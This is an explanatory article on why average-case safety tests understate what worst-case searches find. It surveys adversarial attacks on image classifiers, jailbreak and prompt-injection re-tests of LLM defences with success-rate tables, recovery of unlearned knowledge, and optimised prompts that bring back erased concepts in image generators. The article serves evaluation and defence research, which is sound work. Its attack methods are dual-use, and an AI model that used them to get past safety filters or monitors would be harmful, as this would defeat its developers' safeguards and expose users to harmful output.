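# Why average-case safety evaluation understates what a worst-case search finds

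## What an average-case test and a worst-case search measure

Safety evaluation tests an AI model for outputs its developer wants to prevent, such as a chatbot's instructions for making a poison or a kind of picture that an image generator's maker tried to remove. An average-case evaluation runs the model on prompts (the inputs a user types) from a fixed list or a random sample and reports how often it fails. A worst-case search looks, within stated limits, for the prompts on which the model is most likely to fail. On the same model, the search usually finds far more failure than the average-case evaluation does. Researchers have seen this in image classifiers, image generators and the large language models behind chatbots. The two results are compatible because the methods estimate different quantities.

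### Elicitation probability, its mean and its maximum

A generative model picks its output partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore use the elicitation probability p(x) of a prompt x, which is the chance that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. They found many prompts with p(x) above zero but below 0.01, including attack prompts that the model refused most of the time.

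One output per prompt gives only a rough estimate of p(x). *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. The single answer misclassified about 7.5% of prompts. Such errors largely cancel in an average over many prompts, but not in a search for the bad prompts.

The average-case rate is the mean of p(x) over some distribution of prompts. The worst case is the maximum of p(x) over an allowed set, such as every prompt under a certain length. If the allowed set contains every prompt in the distribution, the maximum is at least as large as the mean, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

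*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) draws the same distinction for image classifiers, which label pictures. It defines "expected risk" as the mean loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) over the data, and "worst-case risk" as the highest loss on any input that the data distribution could produce. Nobody can compute the worst-case risk, so the paper uses a compromise called adversarial risk, which takes the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of each test picture and averages these losses over the pictures. Most published attack figures for language models also combine a maximum with a mean. An attack success rate is the share of forbidden targets for which the attack obtained the unwanted output, so it is roughly the maximum over ways of asking for each target, averaged over the targets.

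A real search cannot show that it has found the maximum of p(x), because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. The p(x) of the prompt it returns is only a lower bound on the maximum. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, than particles in the known universe. The space remains large even when it is limited to known attacks. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built prompts by combining 875 harmful requests with up to three of 397 known attack techniques, which gives about ten million combinations of techniques for each request.

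Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus the risk the attack uncovers. Obscurity always makes the model look safer than it is, by an unknown amount, whereas the error in a sample mean can fall either way and shrinks at a known rate as the sample grows. A search can also overstate risk. The lower bound on the worst case is the true p(x) of the prompt found, and a search that judges thousands of prompts on one output each will pick some that scored high by chance. The winning prompt needs fresh samples before its score is reported.

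### Ten bad prompts in ten thousand

Suppose a model accepts only 10,000 different prompts. Ten of them each cause a failure with probability 0.9, and the rest never do. The average failure rate is 10 × 0.9 / 10,000, or 0.09%. If a tester draws 500 prompts at random and takes one output from each, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.9991 to the power 500, or about 64%.

If the true failure rate is r, then n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives r ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 prompts with no failures, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.6%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same rule for a side effect that never appeared in a trial. The tester's statement is correct here, since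 the true average is 0.09%. But a search that reaches any one of the ten bad prompts finds a failure rate of 90% on that prompt, a thousand times the average.

Taking more outputs from each of the 500 prompts would barely help. About 60% of random samples of 500 prompts include none of the ten that can produce a failure, and in those cases more outputs can't reveal one.

Suppose a second model fails on each of the 10,000 prompts with probability 0.0009. Its average failure rate is also 0.09%, and a tester is just as likely to see no failures, but its worst case is only 0.09%. Counting failures in a random sample cannot distinguish the two models, however large the sample, even though a determined attacker can find a prompt for the first that works nine times in ten.

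Average-case tests are still useful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the chance that a test finds no failures at different sample sizes. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no failures, and most public benchmarks are larger than that. At a failure rate of 0.1%, meeting the same standard takes about 3,000 prompts, and AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, would show no failures 59% of the time. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers tend to produce many variants of one template. With 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, Kaur estimates that the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one.

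### A scale from mean to maximum

The mean and the maximum are the two ends of one scale. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) defines this scale with a single parameter, q. The method raises every loss to the power q, averages the results, and takes the q-th root. At q = 1 this gives the ordinary mean. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and the result approaches the maximum. With p(x) in place of the loss, the ten-in-ten-thousand model scores 0.09% at q = 1, 2.8% at q = 2, 45% at q = 10 and 84% at q = 100, approaching its maximum of 90%.

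Rice and colleagues tried the measure on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, allowing a slight change to every pixel. They trained one classifier in the ordinary way, one on photos with random noise, and one on photos that an attack had altered (adversarial training). A higher loss means the classifier did worse.

| Training | q = 1 (mean) | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss found by attack |
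|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained classifier ranks worst of the three by the mean but best at q = 100, and its loss under attack is about a tenth of the others'. The choice between average and worst case can therefore change which model a developer should prefer, as well as how alarming the figure looks.

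Random sampling also gives poor estimates well before the end of the scale. For the ordinary classifier at q = 1,000, sampling 500 random changes per picture gave an estimate of 1.216. The table's figure of 4.991 comes from a method that starts with random changes, shifts its sampling step by step towards regions of high loss, and takes the geometric mean of the sampled losses.

There are arguments for using a measure between the mean and the maximum. Rice and colleagues argue that a maximum may depend on a region so small that no random change would ever land in it, while a mean can overlook regions that are small but not negligible. Jones and colleagues similarly worry that optimisers can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) find that guarding against the worst case during training can be overly conservative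 and reduce ordinary performance. These are good arguments where inputs arrive by chance. They are much weaker against an attacker, who does not draw prompts at random and can use a tiny region as well as a large one after locating it.

Wang and colleagues' search favours prompts that a model passes about half the time, because prompts that it always or never passes reveal little about the limits of its ability. This is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't measure how a model performs on its worst prompt.

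### Benign prompts, plain requests and optimised prompts

The size of the gap between average-case and worst-case results depends on which prompts the average covers, and papers do not always distinguish between the kinds of prompt. Benign prompts come from ordinary use, with no attempt to obtain forbidden output. Plain requests are direct attempts to obtain it. Optimised prompts are found by a search that uses the tested model's responses, scores or gradients.

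The failure rate on benign prompts measures how often a model fails in ordinary use. Plain harmful requests test whether it refuses when the user's aim is obvious. Measuring what optimisation adds requires comparing optimised prompts with plain requests for the same targets. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) made this type of comparison, using tools designed to improve prompts on harmless tasks to search for safety failures. The average danger score of Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, rose from 0.09 to 0.79. Comparing optimised prompts with benign ones would change both the user's aim and the search, so the gap between ordinary use and determined misuse cannot all be attributed to the optimiser.

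*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that a prompt's wording and its aim can vary separately. One of its benchmarks, WildJailbreak, has 2,000 harmful prompts in adversarial framing such as role play, and 210 harmless prompts in similar framing as a check. These prompts are harder than plain requests, but they are not optimised against the model being tested. They stay the same for every model, so running them is still an average-case evaluation. A search against the particular model may find a higher failure rate.

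Plain-request baselines can also be misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a set of 160 "harmful" prompts on which models had complied 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Including harmless prompts means the baseline partly measures helpfulness, which makes the model look unsafe and leaves less room for an attack to raise the compliance rate.

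They also gave the plain request as many tries as the attack. They sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of the 160 prompts, at a setting that makes the output very random, and counted a prompt as a success if any answer complied. The success rate was 83%. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries per prompt, though with a different grader. Most of that attack's apparent advantage over a single plain request therefore disappears when the plain request also gets 50 tries.

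### Why the two figures part

Rarity alone is enough to make an average-case test understate what a worst-case search finds, as the ten bad prompts show. Real failures are also concentrated in a few cases. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the pairs of prompt and model produced no failure in three samples, and a small subset accounted for most of the failures. Rare failures then appear when a model is used at scale. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. A million random prompts to the model in the example would produce about 900 failures.

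The test prompts may also come from a different distribution than the attacker's. Kaur shows that a clean result on one distribution places no limit on the failure rate under another, unless something links the two. All the failures could come from prompts that the test rarely includes and the attacker often uses. In Kaur's measurements, prompts from two leading safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare the benchmarks with, so whether they resemble real attacks is an open question.

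An optimiser also uses each result to choose the next input, whereas a random test picks each prompt without regard to earlier results. In the attacks on image classifiers by Uesato and colleagues, the program computes which small change to the pixels would most reduce the classifier's margin for the right label, makes the change, and repeats. Where it cannot compute the direction of that change, it estimates it from pairs of random trial changes. This works only if the search can distinguish inputs that almost cause a failure from inputs that come nowhere close. In the 10,000-prompt example, a search that saw only pass or fail would have nothing to guide it and would need about a thousand draws, on average, to hit a bad prompt. To do better, it needs a finer signal, such as the model's internal scores, or some regularity in where the bad prompts lie.

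Finally, an attacker can try again and may need only one success. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a p(x) of 0.01 yields at least one failure in 392 samples 98% of the time.

### What the attacker can see and spend

How close a search comes to the maximum depends on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters (the numbers set by training), and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can't see the model's internals. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists degrees of black-box access: a limited number of queries, the model's probabilities or only its final answer, or access to the training data. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that researchers had used the same label for slightly different threat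 models, so a paper has to state exactly what access its attacker had.

A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, because black-box attackers know less about the model. Resistance to black-box attacks, however, is little evidence of resistance to white-box ones. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a strong white-box attack as a cautious stand-in for weaker, more practical attackers, with the usual proviso that an attack may fail only because its optimiser did not find a successful input.

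*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an attacker by knowledge, constraints (such as how far the input may change) and computational effort. Effort is one part of the attacker's budget, which a study may measure in model calls, computation, elapsed time or hours of human work. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), which reviews 373 studies, lists the attempt budget, threat model, grader and defence setting among the conditions on which attack success depends.

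Not everyone accepts that the definition of safety should include a budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that limiting an attacker's computation, for example to a few thousand steps, is not meaningful, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is hard to dispute for attacks that take seconds. The argument is weaker when an attack takes weeks of skilled work, or when the model sits behind a service whose operator can count queries and cut them off.

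## Defences tested on fixed attacks and then on adaptive ones

A developer who wants to improve a model's worst case adds a defence, such as further training, a filter on the inputs or a warning in the model's instructions. The easiest way to test it is to run a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attack takes more work, because someone has to design or optimise it against that particular defence. Several research groups have re-tested published defences with adaptive attacks, and most of the defences that had looked nearly perfect failed. These failures first appeared in defences for image classifiers.

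### Hidden gradients in image classifiers

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. On CIFAR-10 a common limit lets each pixel value move by about 8 steps on a scale of 256. The standard search starts from a picture x₀ close to the original and repeats the step

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · g)

where g is the direction in which the classifier's loss rises fastest, α is the step size, and Proj pulls the picture back inside the limit if the step went too far. If a defence makes g useless, the search goes nowhere and the tester concludes that the classifier is robust.

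A defence can make a gradient-based search fail without correcting any of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded picture unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Somewhat larger changes, still within the limit, push pixels over a rounding threshold. Some of these changes still flip the label, but the search can no longer find them.

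*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways this happens and a workaround for each. Some defences include an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if that operation had returned the picture unchanged, which is nearly true. Other defences alter the picture at random, which makes a gradient from one run unreliable on the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Others put the picture through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. In that case, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables whose gradient does neither.

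The paper applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors claimed that all nine could withstand a white-box attacker, but seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat model specified for each defence. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, and to 55% for the seventh. The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy, in line with its inventors' claims, and the other kept 15%.

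A tester can often spot a hidden gradient without inventing a new attack. If 100,000 random changes to a picture turn up an error that the gradient search missed, the search is failing, because a working worst-case search should do at least as well as random sampling. Something is also wrong if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, or if an attacker who may change the picture without limit still fails on some pictures.

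### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues then re-tested thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. Better attacks cut the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published figures, and most of the defences gave no extra robustness. The team sent its results to the inventors of every defence, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

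The earlier adaptive tests were usually too complicated or aimed at the wrong thing. Many authors had reused an attack that broke a previous defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had optimised a loss that could be maximised without fooling the classifier. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues also found that several defences weakened adversarial training when combined with it, because the attack used in training was too weak to find real errors.

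No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Later evidence weakens that conclusion. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of published image defences and asked the agents to break them. One agent broke 13% of the real defences and 75% of a simplified set written as homework exercises. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defences and 54% of the simplified set. Those models date from early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what an agent could do now.

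Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved, and they expected language models to be harder still. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels smoothly along a gradient, but can only change text a whole token at a time. There is also an agreed formula for a wrong label but not for a harmful answer. Automated attacks had outperformed people on images, but people were still finding worse failures in language models than the optimisers were. A weak automated search is therefore an even poorer guide to a chatbot's worst case than to a classifier's.

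### Twelve language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden output. Others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

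Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search, all of which propose an input, score the result, keep the promising candidates and try again:

- A gradient method swapped tokens to lower the model's loss on a target answer. They used it on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking language model made five attempts per session, over 32 sessions for each target, and its weights changed to favour whatever had scored well.
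- The random search kept a pool of candidate texts. A language model rewrote them in the light of earlier results, and a second model scored each from 1 to 10, with a ceiling of 800 queries to the defended system.
- Human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

The clearest comparison comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters planted instructions while handling simulated office and travel tasks. The table gives the success rates of the benchmark's own fixed attack and of the random search.

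| Defence | What it does | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 75% |
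| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The table has no fixed-attack column for GPT-5 Mini because every entry would be zero, even with no defence. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini was safe without one. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent completed 39% of its legitimate tasks with the filter on, against 74% without it.

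Defences built into the model by training did no better. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the random search reached 96%. Circuit Breakers disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful. Reinforcement learning defeated it on every target tried from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and also defeated StruQ, which trains the model to keep instructions and data apart.

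Two of the defences depended on a secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. Data Sentinel hides a key in a test instruction and checks whether the model can still repeat it after reading the untrusted text. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past Data Sentinel and made the model do a task other than the one assigned with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

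Human attackers did best. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the random search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it pools all the participants but counts only one run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

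The competition also shows the gap between average and worst case within one set of attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against the undefended agent and 0.4% against the same agent with MELON. MELON cut the average success rate almost 28-fold, but some submissions still worked, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

Later tests also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but the size of the gap differs. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on 40 cases chosen because the target model was vulnerable to them. It reports low success rates for fixed attacks and rates of up to 50.0% for adaptive ones, well below those that Nasr and colleagues reached.

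### An optimiser, a benchmark with repeated rounds, and a team of people

A smaller study by Shamsi and colleagues made the comparison by searching over the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Three optimisers each searched for one system prompt that would make the answers more dangerous on average across a set of harmful questions, drawing on 150 questions from two public benchmarks. The experiment raised Qwen 3 8B's danger score from 0.09 to 0.79. The best optimiser raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 0.215 to 0.623, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 0.046 to 0.347 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.645 to 0.774.

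The search had to find one system prompt for all the questions, so a separate search for each question might have found more. But GPT-5.1 both guided the search and graded the result, so some of the rise may reflect quirks in its grading rather than a real change in the answers. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 of its scores by hand and agreed with them.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios built for the machine-learning conference ICML. In each scenario, an attacking model controls one piece of text that a defending model has to process, such as a supplier's questionnaire or a reply to a paper's reviewers. The attacker wins if the defender breaks a specified rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the others. Claude Opus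 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

An attacker with 15 tries would succeed more often than an attacker with one, even without learning from them, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with 15 tries but no such history won none. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that, across four jailbreak defences and two models, success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points when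 the attacker could try again. But on one model, Qwen, most of the rise remained when the attacker never saw a response. How much an attacker gains from feedback evidently depends on the task. Getting a particular account number into a particular field may take more trial and error than getting a model to stop refusing.

The attacker also benefits when the defender starts each round without a record of earlier ones. In another control, giving the defender that record cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. Keeping a history for each user might therefore help an operator somewhat, but only if the attacker cannot open a new account.

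Human attackers had already outdone automated attacks in a 2024 Scale AI study by Li, Han and colleagues, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Experienced testers tried to obtain 240 harmful outputs from defended versions of Llama 3 8B through an ordinary chat window. Each tester had 30 minutes per output, and up to three could try in turn. The study also ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single message, for the same outputs, and counted an automated success if any of the six worked.

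| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The automated attacks here were worst-case searches, and two of them had full access to the model's internals, yet against RR and LAT they fell far short of the worst case. Nasr and colleagues later tested RR under the name Circuit Breakers, and the reported attack success rate against it rose from 8.3% under six automated attacks to 51.7% under human testers and 100% under reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning attack had information about the model's probabilities that the human testers lacked, so the differences between the three figures do not reflect attacker skill alone.

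The Scale AI team also attacked a model that had undergone unlearning, training meant to remove chosen knowledge. The method, RMU, had cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 70.7% to 28.0%. That was close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggested that the knowledge was gone. Li and colleagues turned 43 of the test's questions into open ones. Human testers with no technical background in biosecurity still recovered answers to 22 of them in 240 hours of work, compared with 11 for the six automated attacks combined.

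Li and colleagues warn against treating these results as a direct comparison of human and automated attackers. Only the human attackers could hold a conversation, and 92% of their successful attacks on the harmful requests took more than one turn. The two groups also had different budgets.

### Why a tuned defence passes

A list of known attacks consists of prompts that worked on some earlier model. Training a new model to refuse them, or a filter to recognise them, lowers the elicitation probability of those prompts and similar ones. Rerunning the unchanged list tests the new model at the old model's weak points, but the new model may have different ones.

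In the earlier example, ten of 10,000 prompts each cause the model to fail nine times in ten. Suppose a benchmark lists nine of those ten, and the developer trains the model to refuse them. The failure rate on the benchmark drops from 90% to zero. The average over all 10,000 prompts also drops, from 0.09% to 0.009%, which is a real improvement for ordinary users. The worst-case failure rate is still 90%, because the training didn't affect the tenth prompt.

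Real defences generalise better than this, but often not enough. The commercial and open filters that Nasr and colleagues examined are mostly small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Many of the attacks that got past them looked like ordinary requests, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Image researchers had met the same problem when they trained classifiers on ready-made perturbations, which gave little protection. The classifier that kept 47% accuracy was trained by running a fresh attack on the current model at every step.

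Attacks also often fail on models they weren't made for, which makes any shared list of attacks a weaker test than it looks. Jain and colleagues saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The inputs worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they were made for, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. If a benchmark used attacks made for last year's models, a low success rate against newer models would partly reflect the age of the attacks.

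A fixed list of attacks may rank defences incorrectly. On one of the two models in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, one defence was stronger in the fixed test and another was stronger in the adaptive test. A developer who relied on the fixed test could have installed the defence that was weaker against adaptive attacks.

### Is the adaptive attacker realistic?

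Some developers of defences treat adaptive attacks as a separate question. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, claims robustness only to injections written without reference to the defended model. It argues that an attacker who can query a particular model repeatedly has an additional capability. This is a fair limit on the claim, and many attackers do just copy attacks from the internet. The paper also reports attempting an adaptive test, but the optimiser's reward stayed at zero for most configurations, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that this failure is not evidence of robustness.

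Nasr and colleagues reply that testing these defences resembles computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular system. A defender cannot choose the attacker, and real attacks will differ from those in any public test set. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they object to calling a defence robust on that basis. They recommend giving human testers full details of the defence.

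Their results also suggest that attacks depend less on inside knowledge and great effort than the objection implies. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the random search succeeded 76% of the time with no information that the defence existed, and 95% of the time with exact details of how it worked. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The Scale AI testers needed 13 to 17 minutes on average for a successful attack on a harmful request.

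The studies differed in how much access attackers had to the system. Both re-tests of image defences were white-box, because the defences were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Nasr and colleagues' gradient method needed the model's parameters, and their reinforcement learning used the probabilities the model assigned to particular words, which many commercial services do not reveal. Their random search used the system's responses and, when a filter was in place, the filter's confidence score. Their human competitors watched the agent's reasoning and actions.

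Shamsi and colleagues' optimiser, Jain and colleagues' benchmark and the human attacks at Scale AI used only black-box access, but the level of access varied. Shamsi and colleagues rewrote the system prompt, which an outsider using a chatbot normally cannot do, and Jain and colleagues told the attacker how each attempt had scored. The Scale AI testers had the least access, since they could only chat and choose among three randomness settings, but they still got past every defence in the table more than half the time.

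The attacker's effort matters more against the strongest current models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that 13% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, when the attacker had 150 queries, and 34% succeeded at the full budget. A service that detects and blocks repeated probing could keep an attacker's success rate near 13%.

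Some defences survive adaptive attack. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main text over later additions that contradicted it, then let the attacker start again. In two scenarios that relied on faked authority, the attacker's successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In a scenario about leaking a password, they stayed at 18 in 45. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because planted instructions cannot then change the plan. Their attack was bound to fail against such defences in most of the scenarios, though these defences also limit the tasks an agent can do.

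*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An adaptive attacker tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A defence that used ordinary program code to check each response for the secrets before delivering it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works when the developer can specify exactly what a response must not contain, which is possible for a password but much harder for harmful advice.

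## Image generators with an erased concept, under ordinary and optimised prompts

Image generators allow a cleaner comparison of average-case and worst-case results than chatbots do. A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a prompt and a starting pattern of random noise, and the same prompt and noise give the same picture. A tester who keeps the noise fixed can therefore attribute any difference in the picture to the prompt. Testers also know what to look for, because concept erasure alters a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, artist's style or kind of content. They can usually use an image classifier to check whether the concept has come back.

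### How a generator draws and what erasure changes

The experiments below mostly use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public model from 2022. Its text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, looks up a list of numbers for each one (the token's embedding) and combines them into a representation of the whole prompt. A second network, the U-Net, starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. At every step it predicts the noise in the current picture, and its cross-attention layers feed the prompt's representation into that prediction. Training adds known noise to captioned pictures and reduces the squared error between that noise and the U-Net's prediction.

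Removing unwanted pictures from the training data and starting again is expensive, so most erasure methods edit the finished model. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes a copy of the U-Net so that, when the prompt names the concept c, the copy predicts

ε(x) − η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

ε(x) is the original model's noise prediction for the noisy picture x with no prompt, ε(x, c) is its prediction when the prompt is the concept's name, and η sets the strength. The bracketed term is the direction in which the name moves the picture, and the copy learns to move it in the opposite direction.

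UCE (Unified Concept Editing) solves directly for new cross-attention matrices instead of training them gradually, so that a phrase naming the erased concept, such as "a photo of an airplane", has nearly the same effect as an empty prompt while unrelated phrases keep their usual effect. RECE edits a UCE model further to make it withstand optimised prompts. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) trains the cross-attention layers to ignore the concept's words. SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) steers each generation step away from the unwanted concept without changing the model's weights.

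Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Receler* that methods such as UCE and FMN are vulnerable to rephrasing because they only break the link between particular words and the image. A model with "car" erased may still draw jeeps. Their own method, also called Receler, inserts a small eraser after each cross-attention layer, with 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. Training alternates between optimising extra embeddings that bring the concept back when attached to its name, while the eraser is fixed, and training the eraser to suppress the result, while those embeddings are fixed. AdvUnlearn also trains against attacks, but it changes the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged. Both methods apply adversarial training, which had worked best for image classifiers, to image generators.

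### A prefix of three to five tokens

In the founding experiment, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023, *To Generate or Not?*) ran an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk against five erasure methods. The attack takes a plain prompt that names or describes the erased concept and searches for tokens to put in front of it, five for broad concepts such as nudity and three for styles and objects.

The search needs a target picture that contains the concept. It adds known noise ε to that picture and looks for the prompt c′ that minimises the erased model's average squared error in predicting the noise:

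E ‖ε − ε*(x_target, c′)‖²

where ε* is the erased model's prediction and x_target is the noisy target picture. A low error means that the model finds the picture a good match for the prompt. This turns the generator into a classifier of its own pictures, so the attacker does not need a separate classifier or a copy of the original model. The target picture can come from the internet. At each of 40 steps the search follows the gradient to better embeddings and then moves to the nearest real tokens. This takes an average of 26 to 39 minutes per prompt on one workstation graphics card, and it requires full access to the erased model.

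Zhang and colleagues compared the same requests with and without the prefix. For the painting style, they counted a success if the classifier ranked "Van Gogh" first (top-1) or among the first three (top-3).

| Erased concept | Method | Plain request | Optimised prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh style, top-1 | ESD | 2% | 32% |
| Van Gogh style, top-3 | ESD | 16% | 76% |
| Van Gogh style, top-1 | UCE | 62% | 94% |
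| Church | ESD | 14% | 60% |
| Church | FMN | 52% | 96% |
| Parachute | ESD | 4% | 54% |
| Garbage truck | ESD | 2% | 24% |
| Nudity | ESD | 20% | 76% |

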